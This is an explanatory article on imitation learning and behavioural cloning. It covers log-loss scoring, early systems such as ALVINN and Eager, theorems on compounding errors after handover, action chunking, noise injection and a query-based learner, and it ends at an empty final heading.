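# Learning a Task by Predicting an Expert's Actions Before Acting

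## How a learner is trained by predicting an operator

Imitation learning methods learn how to act from an expert's demonstrations, which record what the expert could observe at each moment and what they then did. In one form, the learner follows a human operator through a task, predicts each small action before it happens, and is penalized for its errors. It may act only when its predictions are good enough. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried versions of this on vans, flight simulators, email and meeting calendars. The appeal is that a person stays in control while the machine is still learning. How far accurate predictions justify giving the machine control depends on what it has learned from the operator.

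### The procedure

The expert, or operator, is the person or system that controls the task while the learner watches. The learner is the system that predicts the expert's actions and may later act itself. Before the training loop starts, a designer chooses the primitive action, the smallest unit of behaviour that the learner predicts and is scored on, such as a steering command, a key press or a move in a game.

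1. The expert and the learner receive the same observation.
2. The learner gives a probability to each primitive action that the expert might take. The rule that produces these numbers is its policy; a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.
3. The expert acts, and the world responds to the expert's action alone.
4. The learner receives the action that the expert took, scores its own prediction, and adjusts its policy so that this action becomes more probable in situations of that kind.
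5. The loop repeats until the predictions pass some test. Then comes handover, the point at which the machine begins to carry out the learner's predictions as actions.

The first step is an idealisation. If a driver brakes because a colleague shouted, the stop will appear random to a learner that has only a camera. In the fourth step, the learner is scored before it is adjusted, so every action tests it on something it has not yet trained on.

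Handover can be partial. Some systems can send the expert a query, a request to choose the next action, whenever their own prediction is too uncertain.

Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning in which a policy learns, by supervised training, to predict the expert's action from the situation. The training is supervised because each example pairs a situation with its right answer, which here is whatever the expert did. A stored log works as well as live observation. *Behavioral Cloning (BC)*, a manual page for the software library imitation, calls the method simple but warns that the resulting policy often copes badly with new situations and with its own mistakes.

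That warning affects the choice of test in the fifth step. Open-loop evaluation scores the learner's predictions in situations the expert produced, without carrying them out. Closed-loop evaluation lets the learner act, in simulation or in reality, and scores the results. All the scores from the training loop are open-loop, as are those from shadow mode, in which a company runs a system on live inputs and records its outputs while a human or another system stays in control. In open-loop evaluation, the learner's errors never affect the situations that follow. After handover, a steering command slightly different from the expert's puts the vehicle in a slightly different place, and the next prediction has to start from there. This change in the situations encountered once the learner, rather than the expert, determines what happens next is called distribution shift. Errors can compound in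 this way, and theorems bound how fast.

### Log loss

A forklift operator approaches a blind crossing in a warehouse. The learner gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and the operator stops. Log loss scores this prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the action the operator took, and lower is better. The loss here is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. At the next crossing the operator sounds the horn and reverses, an action the learner gave a probability of only 0.02. The loss is now −ln 0.02, or 3.91, about 37 times as large. If the learner had given that action a probability of zero, the loss would have been infinite.

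Counting correct guesses gives one hit and one miss. The count depends only on which action the learner gave the highest probability, so it would be the same if the learner had given 0.45 to stopping and 0.40 to reversing at the second crossing, even though that would have been a far better prediction.

This has consequences for what the scores encourage. Suppose that, at crossings which look like this one to the learner, the operator stops seven times in ten and otherwise drives on. One learner gives "stop" 0.7 and another gives it 0.99. Both guess "stop" every time, and both are right 70% of the time. Under log loss they part company. If q is the true frequency of stopping and p the probability the learner gives it, the expected loss is

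−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is zero only where p = q, and that point is a minimum. So the learner's loss is lowest, on average, when it predicts the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. In the example, the first learner's expected loss is 0.611 per crossing and the overconfident learner's is 1.389. The property matters for handover because a learner that acts only when its confidence is high needs its probabilities to be accurate.

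Choosing a loss threshold for handover is still difficult with log loss. Even the perfect predictor at that crossing cannot get below 0.611, because the operator's behaviour varies in ways the learner cannot predict from what it observes. A rule that required an average loss under 0.2 would therefore never allow a handover there. In a long aisle where the operator drives straight ahead 99 times in 100 and brakes once, a learner that ignores its camera and always gives 0.99 to "straight ahead" has an expected loss of 0.056. It easily passes the same rule, although it has learned nothing about when to brake. The average loss over routine work can be excellent even if the learner predicts the moments that matter for safety badly, because those moments are too rare to raise it much.

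### Habits, consequences and limits

A learner with a low log loss has learned the operator's habits, at least in situations the operator has been in. It might also have learned a world model and the operator's constraints. A world model predicts what happens next for any given action, including actions the operator would not take. With one, a learner could work out that a forklift with a high load will tip if it turns at speed. A constraint is a limit on states or actions that the operator respects even when breaking it would serve the task. The operator may refuse to cut through the pedestrian lane, even though it is the shortest way to the loading bay.

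The score does not test for either of these directly. Log loss depends only on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, in situations the expert reached. One learner may predict a stop at the crossing because it has learned that forklifts stop at yellow lines, and another because it can anticipate a collision. Their scores will be identical until the line wears away and the first learner no longer predicts the stop. The data may also lack the information a learner would need. If two warehouses differ only in whether the floor of the pedestrian lane is slippery, and the operator never enters the lane, the two logs will be the same, and no learner could tell from them which floor is slippery. An action predictor may still have a world model, but proving that it does takes evidence beyond the score. Predicting an expert well across many varied situations may require one, and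 there are theorems and experiments on when it does.

Constraints are also hard to learn by prediction because they appear only as actions the operator doesn't take. The operator might stay out of the pedestrian lane because site rules forbid it or because the lane is usually slower. A learner that gives "enter the lane" a probability of 0.001 predicts well in either case, and the two explanations lead to different actions only when something unusual happens, such as a fallen pallet blocking the usual aisle. A small probability also doesn't rule the action out. If the machine samples its actions from the learned probabilities, it will enter the lane about ten times in every 10,000 opportunities. Inverse constraint learning tries to solve this by inferring constraints from what an expert with a known goal chose not to do. If the operator wants to deliver quickly and the lane is quicker, the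 detour is evidence of a constraint. This inference needs the goal as an input, which plain action prediction doesn't use.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what the operator is trying to achieve, that would explain the operator's behaviour. A second stage then searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Behavioural cloning copies the operator's actions without inferring a goal, so it learns the operator's detours along with the skill. A system that has the goal may find a better route, but if the inferred reward leaves out some of the operator's reasons, it may find a route that the operator had good reasons to avoid. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, starts from a reward and needs no operator. It tries actions, observes the rewards they earn, and repeats the ones that earn high rewards.

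A learner that uses trial and error discovers the effects of bad actions by taking them, which for a forklift means dropped loads and worse. The passive learner avoids this, since its worst prediction during training only adds an entry of 3.91 to a table and has no effect in the warehouse. But it also doesn't see the effects of actions the expert never takes, and a competent expert never takes most of the dangerous ones. A careful driver's log may not show how a truck behaves halfway into a skid or how to get out of it.

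### Vans, flight simulators and software assistants

The first well-known driving system of this kind ran into that gap. *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), Pomerleau's paper from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, described a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van from camera and laser range-finder input. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 simulated road images with computed steering answers, not on a driver's actions. On new simulated images, its steering was within two steps of the correct curvature, on a 45-step scale, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau also proposed training on real images while a person drove, but noted that the network would have to be shown how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as how to drive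 accurately.

By November 1990, the network was learning from a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that it could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching one. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the method in detail. The network had only five hidden units between a 30-by-32-pixel image and 30 possible steering directions. Its training target was a smooth hill of values centred on the driver's direction, which Pomerleau compares to a probability distribution over the correct direction. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the network would never have seen the view from a van that was off course. A long straight stretch could also make the network forget how to take a bend, because it would see many near-identical images in a row.

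Pomerleau supplied the missing cases with software that made 14 more images from each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right of its true position. The software adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each new image. It then used the 15 images to replace 15 of the 200 stored for training. It discarded the ten for which the network already predicted the steering best and five chosen at random, so that the driver's brief mistakes would not build up in the store. After about 50 rounds of this at about four miles per hour, the van could drive unfamiliar parts of the road at up to 20 miles per hour.

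It was a success, but the driver had not taught the network to recover when it was off course. The programmer supplied that lesson, using geometry to work out how the world looks from the wrong position and how to steer back. The paper also measures readiness by time and rounds of training, and sets no level of prediction error that the network had to reach before it drove. The earlier version had a different weakness at forks in the road, where the network could favour two widely different directions at once, one for each branch. This was a correct prediction of what a driver might do, but using it as a steering command made the van's direction oscillate.

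Researchers next applied the method to pilots. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people flying a simulated aircraft and used a program to induce decision trees from the log. These trees are nested if-then tests on the state of the aircraft. The researchers turned them into autopilot code and tested it by having it fly the simulator on a strictly defined flight plan. This kind of test is called closed-loop evaluation, and a simulator makes it easy to do. A later paper, *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, adds that the aircraft was a Cessna 150 and that three pilots each flew the plan thirty times. It traces the term "behavioural cloning" to work by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie in 1990. The early autopilots could complete a flight, but their rules were hard for people to understand and not very robust to noise. Some later work in the same simulator learned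 the pilot's goals first and then the actions that achieve them.

Office software let the operator decide when to hand over the task. At Apple, Cypher (1991) built *Eager*, which monitored people working in HyperCard, an application for making stacks of linked cards. When Eager detected a repeating pattern, it coloured green the button or text it predicted the user would select next. If the user selected that item, the prediction was confirmed; if not, Eager revised its program. The user could keep working while checking the predictions, and click an icon to let Eager finish the task.

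Seven people tried Eager on three tasks each, without instructions. They did the task correctly in 17 of 21 cases, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Three of the seven clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without first comparing any prediction with their own next step. Yet Cypher reports that every subject was uncomfortable with giving up control. In response, he made Eager save a copy of whatever it was about to change and added a mode that paused for confirmation before each action.

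Cypher also noticed that users could not tell from correct predictions when the program would stop. A user deleting the documents in one folder would see every prediction come true, but the finished program might still go on to delete every document on the disk. Eager therefore had a cautious built-in rule that ended the run at the first natural boundary, such as the last card in a stack. This rule came from the designer, much as the van's recovery lessons had.

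*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Lab, set out an explicit rule for when a learner should take over from the user. Its assistants for mail and meetings compared each new situation with remembered ones and predicted the action the user had taken in the most similar cases. Each prediction had a confidence value, for which the user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a report for the user to inspect later. Each kind of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence for actions that would be hard to undo. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) also suggested letting the assistant act alone only if the meeting was still some way off.

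The confidence value rose when the nearest remembered case with the predicted action was much closer than the nearest case with a different one, and when more of the comparison cases were close. It was not a probability of the kind that log loss rewards, so predictions with a confidence of 0.8 were not necessarily right eight times in ten. Users were meant to choose thresholds by looking at a graph of past correct and incorrect predictions plotted against confidence. In a test with seven such assistants and several months' worth of meetings, most correct predictions came to have high confidence and almost all incorrect ones came to have low confidence. But the users were simulated, with responses that the researchers had written from assigned preferences. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people because they would be less consistent.

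When a user accepted the assistant's suggestion, the system stored the result exactly as if the user had chosen the action unprompted. This matters when reading a score as evidence, because a user who clicks "accept" out of haste adds an example supporting the assistant's own guess, and the assistant will make the same guess with more confidence next time.

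## What theorems say about errors after handover

Even with an accurate score, distribution shift can make the learner do worse after handover. Several theorems bound how far the learner falls short of the expert. Depending on the theorem's assumptions, this shortfall does not depend on the task's length, grows with the square of the length, or grows exponentially with it.

### The quadratic bound

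*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because errors compound, the bound on the learner's extra loss grows quadratically with the number of steps. A simple version can be derived for a task of T steps and an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. The loss for a step is 0 if the step goes as it would under the expert, and at most 1 otherwise. At each step, in the situations the expert reaches, the learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε.

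1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the situations to which ε applies. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, ε gives no information about how the learner behaves. In the worst case, step t and every later step are bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come, the expected number of bad steps is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2.

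If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the learner makes an expected 0.1 mistakes per run while watching. Once in control, it may average up to 5.05 bad steps per run. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected mistakes while watching to 0.2, but about quadruples the limit on bad steps in control, to 20.1.

If an evaluator knows only the average error rate ε over a run of T steps, the bound weakens to εT². An average of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake spoils all 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps is 10.

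Some environments come very close to the worst case. For example, a cart might run along a line with 100 switches. The operator always keeps it on the main track, and one wrong switch sends it onto a siding with no way back. If every step on the siding counts as bad, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 averages 4.89 bad steps, just under the limit of 5.05. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that three states are enough to make the general bound tight.

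The siding might also have an exit that the learner has never seen anyone use. A learner trained only on the operator's log would do just as badly in this case, because the log never includes the siding. But the operator could now teach the way out if the learner could ask, as it can in the DAgger algorithm.

Mistakes do much less damage in parcel sorting. If the operator drops each parcel into a chute and the next one arrives regardless, a mistake affects only one step. The learner is then expected to make 0.1 mistakes per run in control, the same as while watching. If each mistake took five steps to put right, the expected number of bad steps would be about 0.5, and it would still grow only in proportion to T. An error rate of 0.001 is therefore compatible with either 0.1 or about 5 bad steps per run, and determining which applies requires knowledge of the environment.

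### Log loss over whole runs

The bound above starts from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead start from a learner that minimizes log loss, and get a much better result under some conditions.

Their learner has a set Π of candidate policies and n recorded runs by the expert, and it chooses the policy with the lowest total log loss on those runs. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, a policy's total loss over one run is −ln of the probability that it would choose that whole sequence of actions in those situations. The learner therefore chooses the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

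This makes it possible to compare whole runs. Let P(τ) be the probability of a particular run τ, with all its situations and actions, when the expert is in control, and let Q(τ) be its probability when the learner is. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum is over all possible runs. It is 0 if the expert and the learner produce every run with the same probability, and 2 if they have no possible runs in common. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert's own policy is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

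D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded runs, the logarithm is 16.8 and the distance is at most 0.034. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most 4R·D², or 0.134R here, where R is the range of the total reward for a run. If a delivery earns one point, only on arrival, R is 1 and the shortfall is at most 0.134 points whether the route takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound is 13.4 points for 100 steps and 134 for 1,000. In that case the shortfall can grow at most in proportion to the length of the task, while the older guarantee allowed it to grow with the square of the length.

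The improvement comes from counting bad runs instead of bad steps. One learner could average 0.1 mistakes per 100-step run by making one mistake in every tenth run. Another could have the same average by getting every step wrong in one run out of 1,000 and making no mistakes in the rest. On the line with the siding, the first learner would spoil one run in ten and the second one in a thousand. The Hellinger distance limits the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert. This share is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the learner's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. The proof can therefore apply the bound to the learner's situations without an extra factor of T, and each run with a departure loses at most R.

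When the expert is predictable in this sense, the same reasoning turns a log-loss score into a guarantee about whole runs. If the learner samples its actions from its own probabilities and its total log loss averages L per fresh run, it will match the expert through an entire run with probability at least e^(−L). A total of 0.05, or 0.0005 per step over 100 steps, guarantees a match in at least 95% of runs. The forklift learner that always gave 0.99 to "straight ahead" had an average loss of 0.056 per step, or 5.6 over 100 steps, which guarantees a full match in only 0.4% of runs. The handover threshold for loss per step should therefore be stricter for longer tasks. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of the average loss, and a test of 1,000 runs will probably miss a situation that comes up once in 10,000.

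The result has three other conditions that matter in practice. One is that the expert's policy is among the candidates. This fails if the operator responds to shouts the learner can't hear, or if the learner's network is too simple. Even the best candidate may then err on some fraction of steps. For the version of behavioural cloning that counts mistakes, Foster and colleagues give a bound that multiplies this fraction by both R and T, and they say the bound is tight in general. If every step has a point at stake, the quadratic growth returns, and more data won't remove it.

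Another condition is that the learner uses much the same rule throughout the task. If it had to choose separately among ten rules for each of 100 steps, there would be 10^100 candidate policies. The natural logarithm of that number is 230, compared with 13.8 for a million. The distance bound and the number of points at stake would then both grow with T, making the overall bound quadratic again. Most neural networks apply the same parameters at every step, so this condition is often easier to meet than the first.

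The third is that the expert is deterministic, which many human operators are not. For an expert whose choices vary randomly, the main term in the bound becomes proportional to

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices matter. To calculate it, take the difference between the future reward the expert can expect on average at a step and the future reward after the action it happened to choose. Square this, average it over runs and add up the steps. An operator who picks at random between two equally good aisles contributes nothing to σ², although the choice is impossible to predict. An operator who sometimes picks an aisle that makes the delivery late contributes a lot.

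Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many recorded runs, compared with twice as many when the expert is deterministic. If the only reward is a fixed one at the end, the bound still doesn't depend on T. If each step can earn a point, keeping the total shortfall below a fixed number of points may take a number of runs proportional to T². Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. The number of runs needed is again proportional to T if no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

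They also tested the predictions in simulation, using trained neural networks as experts. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They normalized the rewards to keep the range constant. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, which makes the learning problem harder.

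### Continuous actions

These bounds all rely on the learner sometimes choosing exactly the same action as the expert. That makes sense for a key press or a chess move. But if the expert turns a wheel by 3 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.01, that is a mistake by this standard, and the learner will make one at practically every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the earlier guarantees become useless. A learner that estimates a gently varying function from n exact examples can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, yet its expected rate of inexact answers is still 100%. This makes ε equal to 1, so the quadratic bound is useless. The log-loss bound is useless too, because two deterministic policies that never match exactly are at the maximum Hellinger distance of 2. The bound then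 limits the shortfall only to 8R, and the shortfall can't exceed R anyway.

A theory of continuous control therefore has to account for the size of errors and whether small ones stay small. Stability might keep them small. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the commands are fixed in advance, and closed-loop stable under the expert if it holds when the expert reacts to what happens.

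Their main theorem is about systems that are stable in both senses, with smooth, deterministic dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert. They construct a family of such systems in which a learner can achieve a small prediction error on the expert's runs and reduce it with more data. When the learner takes control, its cost on at least one system in the family is at least a constant times 1.05^T times that prediction error, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. Here T is the number of steps, so 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

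The result covers any learner whose final policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. It applies however the learner arrived at that policy, whether by behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, or a method that is given the penalty for every action, provided that the learner had only the expert's runs and no prior knowledge of the dynamics. A learner with that knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

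If the system is not open-loop stable, the lower bound applies without restrictions on the policy. Even if the learner has a memory, changes its behaviour abruptly and uses any kind of randomness, its cost can still grow as 2^T until it reaches its maximum. The theorem requires a system with enough dimensions, roughly 43 for a task of 100 steps. Like the other lower bounds, it proves that bad cases exist but doesn't show that a particular forklift is one of them.

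A one-dimensional example from the same paper explains much of the difficulty. Let x be a cart's distance from the centre of its lane and u the correction that the controller applies. At the next step, the distance is

ξρx + u,

where ρ is known and greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The learner doesn't know which. Suppose that ρ is 1.1 and that the expert keeps the cart exactly in the centre. Then x and u are always zero, and the log is the same for either value of ξ.

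The learner's predictions were perfect throughout the training data. After handover, the cart is one millimetre off centre. Close to the centre, a smooth policy behaves like u = kx for some k, so each step multiplies the distance by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on ξ. These factors differ by 2.2, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and the error grows for at least one value of ξ. If the learner chooses k = −1.1 and ξ is +1, the error vanishes in one step. If ξ is −1, the error more than doubles at each step and reaches about 2.7 metres after ten. Doing nothing is safer, but the error still grows to 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

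This cart is unstable without control, so its drift is unsurprising. For the stable case, Simchowitz and colleagues use a pair of two-dimensional systems, each stable without control. The expert's data show corrections in only one of the two directions. Copying these corrections cancels an interaction between the directions that had kept one of the systems stable. The learner now has to react to errors in the other direction, where it has no data. With one setting of the paper's parameters, the strength of that reaction must be between −2.5 and −0.5 to stabilize the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 to stabilize the second, so no value works for both. A controller that did nothing would leave either system stable, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

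Some controllers avoid the failure in the one-dimensional example. A controller that alternates between k = −1.1 and k = +1.1 cancels the error within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A controller with memory can infer ξ from how the cart responded to its last correction. The main theorem doesn't cover either controller because both use more than the current state.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult stable system and found that, during training, ordinary behavioural cloning got better at predicting held-out expert data but worse at controlling the system. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system recovered from them by itself. More elaborate methods also did better than ordinary behavioural cloning. These included diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action in stages.

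They also prove that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert stabilizes a smooth system and its data are spread widely enough around its usual path. The bound on the cost is then proportional to the length of the task and the prediction error, plus a term for imperfect coverage. The cart's data lack this spread because its operator never left the centre.

### Acting in chunks and disturbing the expert

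*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies two practical remedies: action chunking, which changes how the learner acts, and noise injection, which changes the data it learns from.

A learner that uses action chunking predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the state again. This can help in an open-loop stable system, even though the learner ignores new information in the meantime, because the danger comes from the learner's own reactions. Past errors have time to fade between observations, and the learner has fewer opportunities to react to them wrongly. If an error shrinks by a quarter at each step, only a tenth of it is left after eight steps.

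Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks of actions, the learner's total squared error in control is at most a constant times its squared prediction error on the expert's runs. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. The result assumes that the system is open-loop stable and that the learner's policy doesn't change too sharply from one state to the next. The learner must also plan each chunk using a model of the system, which its policy must stabilize but which need not be accurate. The chunk length needed grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe stability.

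Their experiments support the importance of executing the chunk. In a simulated robot tool-hanging task, they trained policies on 100 expert runs and varied both how many actions the policies predicted and how many they executed before taking a new observation. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while predicting longer sequences had a smaller, less lasting effect. The robot's low-level controller helped because it moved the arm towards whatever position the policy specified, which made the system the policy controlled stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without that stability, action chunking was disastrous.

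For the unstable cart, chunking would only let the error grow by 10% per step, uncorrected, until the chunk ended. Chunking also creates a practical problem in a warehouse, because a machine in the middle of a chunk will not react to a pedestrian. A separate emergency stop could deal with this, but the theorem doesn't include one.

Noise injection is for systems that may be unstable when left alone. The expert gives a command, and the equipment adds a small random disturbance before carrying it out. The log records the command without the disturbance. The disturbances keep pushing the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections.

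This solves the problem of the cart. If a disturbance pushes the cart one millimetre from the centre, the expert will command a correction of −1.1 millimetres when ξ is +1 and +1.1 millimetres when ξ is −1, so the learner can infer the sign of ξ from a single example. Here the expert supplies such examples, whereas Pomerleau had to construct them for his van from shifted images and geometry.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with an even mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, the learner's squared error when it is in control is at most proportional to T times its squared prediction error on that mixture. The proof assumes that the expert stabilizes the system and that the dynamics, the expert's policy and the learner's policy are all smooth. The disturbances can be fairly large, within a limit set by that smoothness, and the bound improves as they get larger. The undisturbed runs are necessary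 because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path. A learner that saw only disturbed runs could predict them well and still be wrong about the path the expert takes without noise.

In HalfCheetah, noise injection, which collected all its data in advance, did about as well as DAgger and another method that repeatedly adjusts data collection to the learner's errors. In a simulated humanoid task, it was more reliable than both. At a high noise level, the HalfCheetah policy's performance collapsed when it was trained on the disturbed commands, but improved when it was trained on the expert's intended commands. The proportion of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

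The experts in these experiments were trained policies. A human operator might get tired of a machine that doesn't do quite what they asked. Noise injection would also make learning by watching somewhat less safe, because the disturbances, though small, happen in the warehouse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding the same noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

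### Choosing the right guarantee

The log-loss theorem and the continuous-action theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about how closely the learner can match the expert. If the primitive actions are moves in a game or buttons in an email program, the learner can match the expert exactly, and low log loss over whole runs can be strong evidence that it will perform well after handover. The length of the task then matters mainly because it can affect the reward at stake and the complexity of the policy. If the primitive actions are motor commands, a learner with a small average error can still fail, so a designer also needs to know how the system responds to disturbances.

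Turning continuous actions into discrete ones, as Pomerleau did with steering directions, makes an exact match possible, but it also introduces a rounding error whenever the driver's real steering angle falls between two options. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can grow exponentially, like any other error. It disappears only if the expert chooses from the same discrete options, as someone driving with a keyboard would.

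Continuous actions don't always cause exponential errors. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern specially constructed systems. But the result covers only one walker, and the log-loss theorem doesn't guarantee that another machine with continuous actions will behave the same way.

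Designers can partly control whether the system is stable. It may be stable if the learner predicts target positions and a separate controller reaches them, even when it would be unstable if the learner predicted motor forces. The tool-hanging robot benefited from this choice. Designers make it before training, as part of choosing the primitive action.

A change made at handover can increase a learner's errors even if it is meant to improve safety. For example, a designer might add a filter that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed such a filter for a finite set of states and actions. If the filter was also part of training, the imitation error grew at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the designer added it only afterwards, the error could grow with the square of that length.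 The filter still kept the actions safe, but it could lead the learner into states it had never visited in training, where it had not learned how to recover.

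## Learners that act only when their predictions are secure

Handover can be partial. A learner could take over the long aisles in its first week and leave the blind crossings to the operator for a year, or it could decide at every step whether to act or send a query. Maes and Kozierok's office assistants worked roughly this way, with a confidence threshold for each kind of action. But a good query rule has to distinguish between two causes of uncertainty, which a confidence threshold doesn't do. A query will help if the learner has seen too few crossings, but the learner will gain nothing from further queries if the operator's choices at a crossing vary for reasons the camera can't show.

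### A shortlist of possible experts

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed a learner that acts only when its predictions are secure. It starts with a finite or countable collection of models of the expert. Each model is a complete policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each also has a prior weight, the probability before any data arrive that it is the expert's true policy.

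Whenever the expert acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Each model's resulting posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−L), where L is the model's total log loss on the expert's actions so far.

The learner then makes a shortlist by ranking the models by posterior weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives a longer shortlist. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If α is 0.1, the cutoff for the third model is 0.099, so the learner keeps only the first two. If α is 0.05, that cutoff falls to 0.0495, so the learner also keeps the third model but still drops the fourth.

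For each action a, the learner uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it, m(a). These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner sends a query with the remaining probability,

θ = 1 − Σ m(a).

At a junction, one shortlisted model might assign probabilities of 0.7 to "left" and 0.3 to "right", while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.6 for "left" and 0.3 for "right", so the learner turns left by itself 60% of the time, turns right by itself 30% and asks the operator the remaining 10%. A third model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would lower the minimum for "left" to 0.1 and raise the query probability to 0.6.

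If every shortlisted model gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the learner would never ask. It would turn left seven times in ten, as the operator does, even though nobody could predict any particular turn. The learner asks only when the models' predictions differ, so randomness that they all predict doesn't lead to a question.

Only the expert's own choices change the weights. Because the learner doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the expert, it avoids the loop in which an office assistant stored a hastily accepted suggestion as a new example.

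### Guarantees without a restart

The theorems about errors after handover assume that the task starts afresh with each run. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study a learner with one unbroken history, like a sales representative who can't restart a relationship with a client after a bad email.

Let w be the prior weight of the expert's true policy, A the number of possible actions, and θₜ the query probability at step t. The first theorem puts a limit on the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities, for ever:

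E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = Aα⁻³(24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the query probability must fall towards zero, but the queries need not stop. A query probability of 1/√t, for example, would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and queries would continue after that at an ever lower rate.

A learner could meet this limit by never asking anything, so the second theorem is just as important. It shows that the expert's true policy stays on the shortlist at every step with probability at least

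1 − α/w.

If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this is 99%. As long as the true policy is on the shortlist, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the expert is to take it. If the expert would never enter the pedestrian lane, the minimum for that action is zero, so the learner won't enter it either.

Queries complicate this slightly because they give the expert an extra chance to choose each action. In the junction example, if the first model is correct, the learner turns right by itself with probability 0.3, and the expert's answers to queries add 0.03, for a total of 0.33. In general, an action can be at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the expert in control. If θ never exceeds 0.1 over 50 steps, any sequence of events becomes at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. An accident with a probability of one in a million under the expert would then have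 a probability of at most about 117 in a million.

That calculation needs a limit on θ at every step, which nobody has in advance. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result that does without one. Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps when the expert always acts, and let x = t²s/(27p). The probability that it happens with the learner in place, while the true policy remains on the shortlist, is at most

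t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.5, an α of 0.05 and 100 steps, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about 10⁻⁹²³. The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely, but the bound is far too weak to certify a machine such as a forklift.

It also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means an action must affect the world and the expert in the same way whether the learner or the expert chose it. Human operators may well break this condition. An operator who answers one query an hour has probably stopped watching the road, and might choose worse actions than if they had been driving.

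### The travel agency

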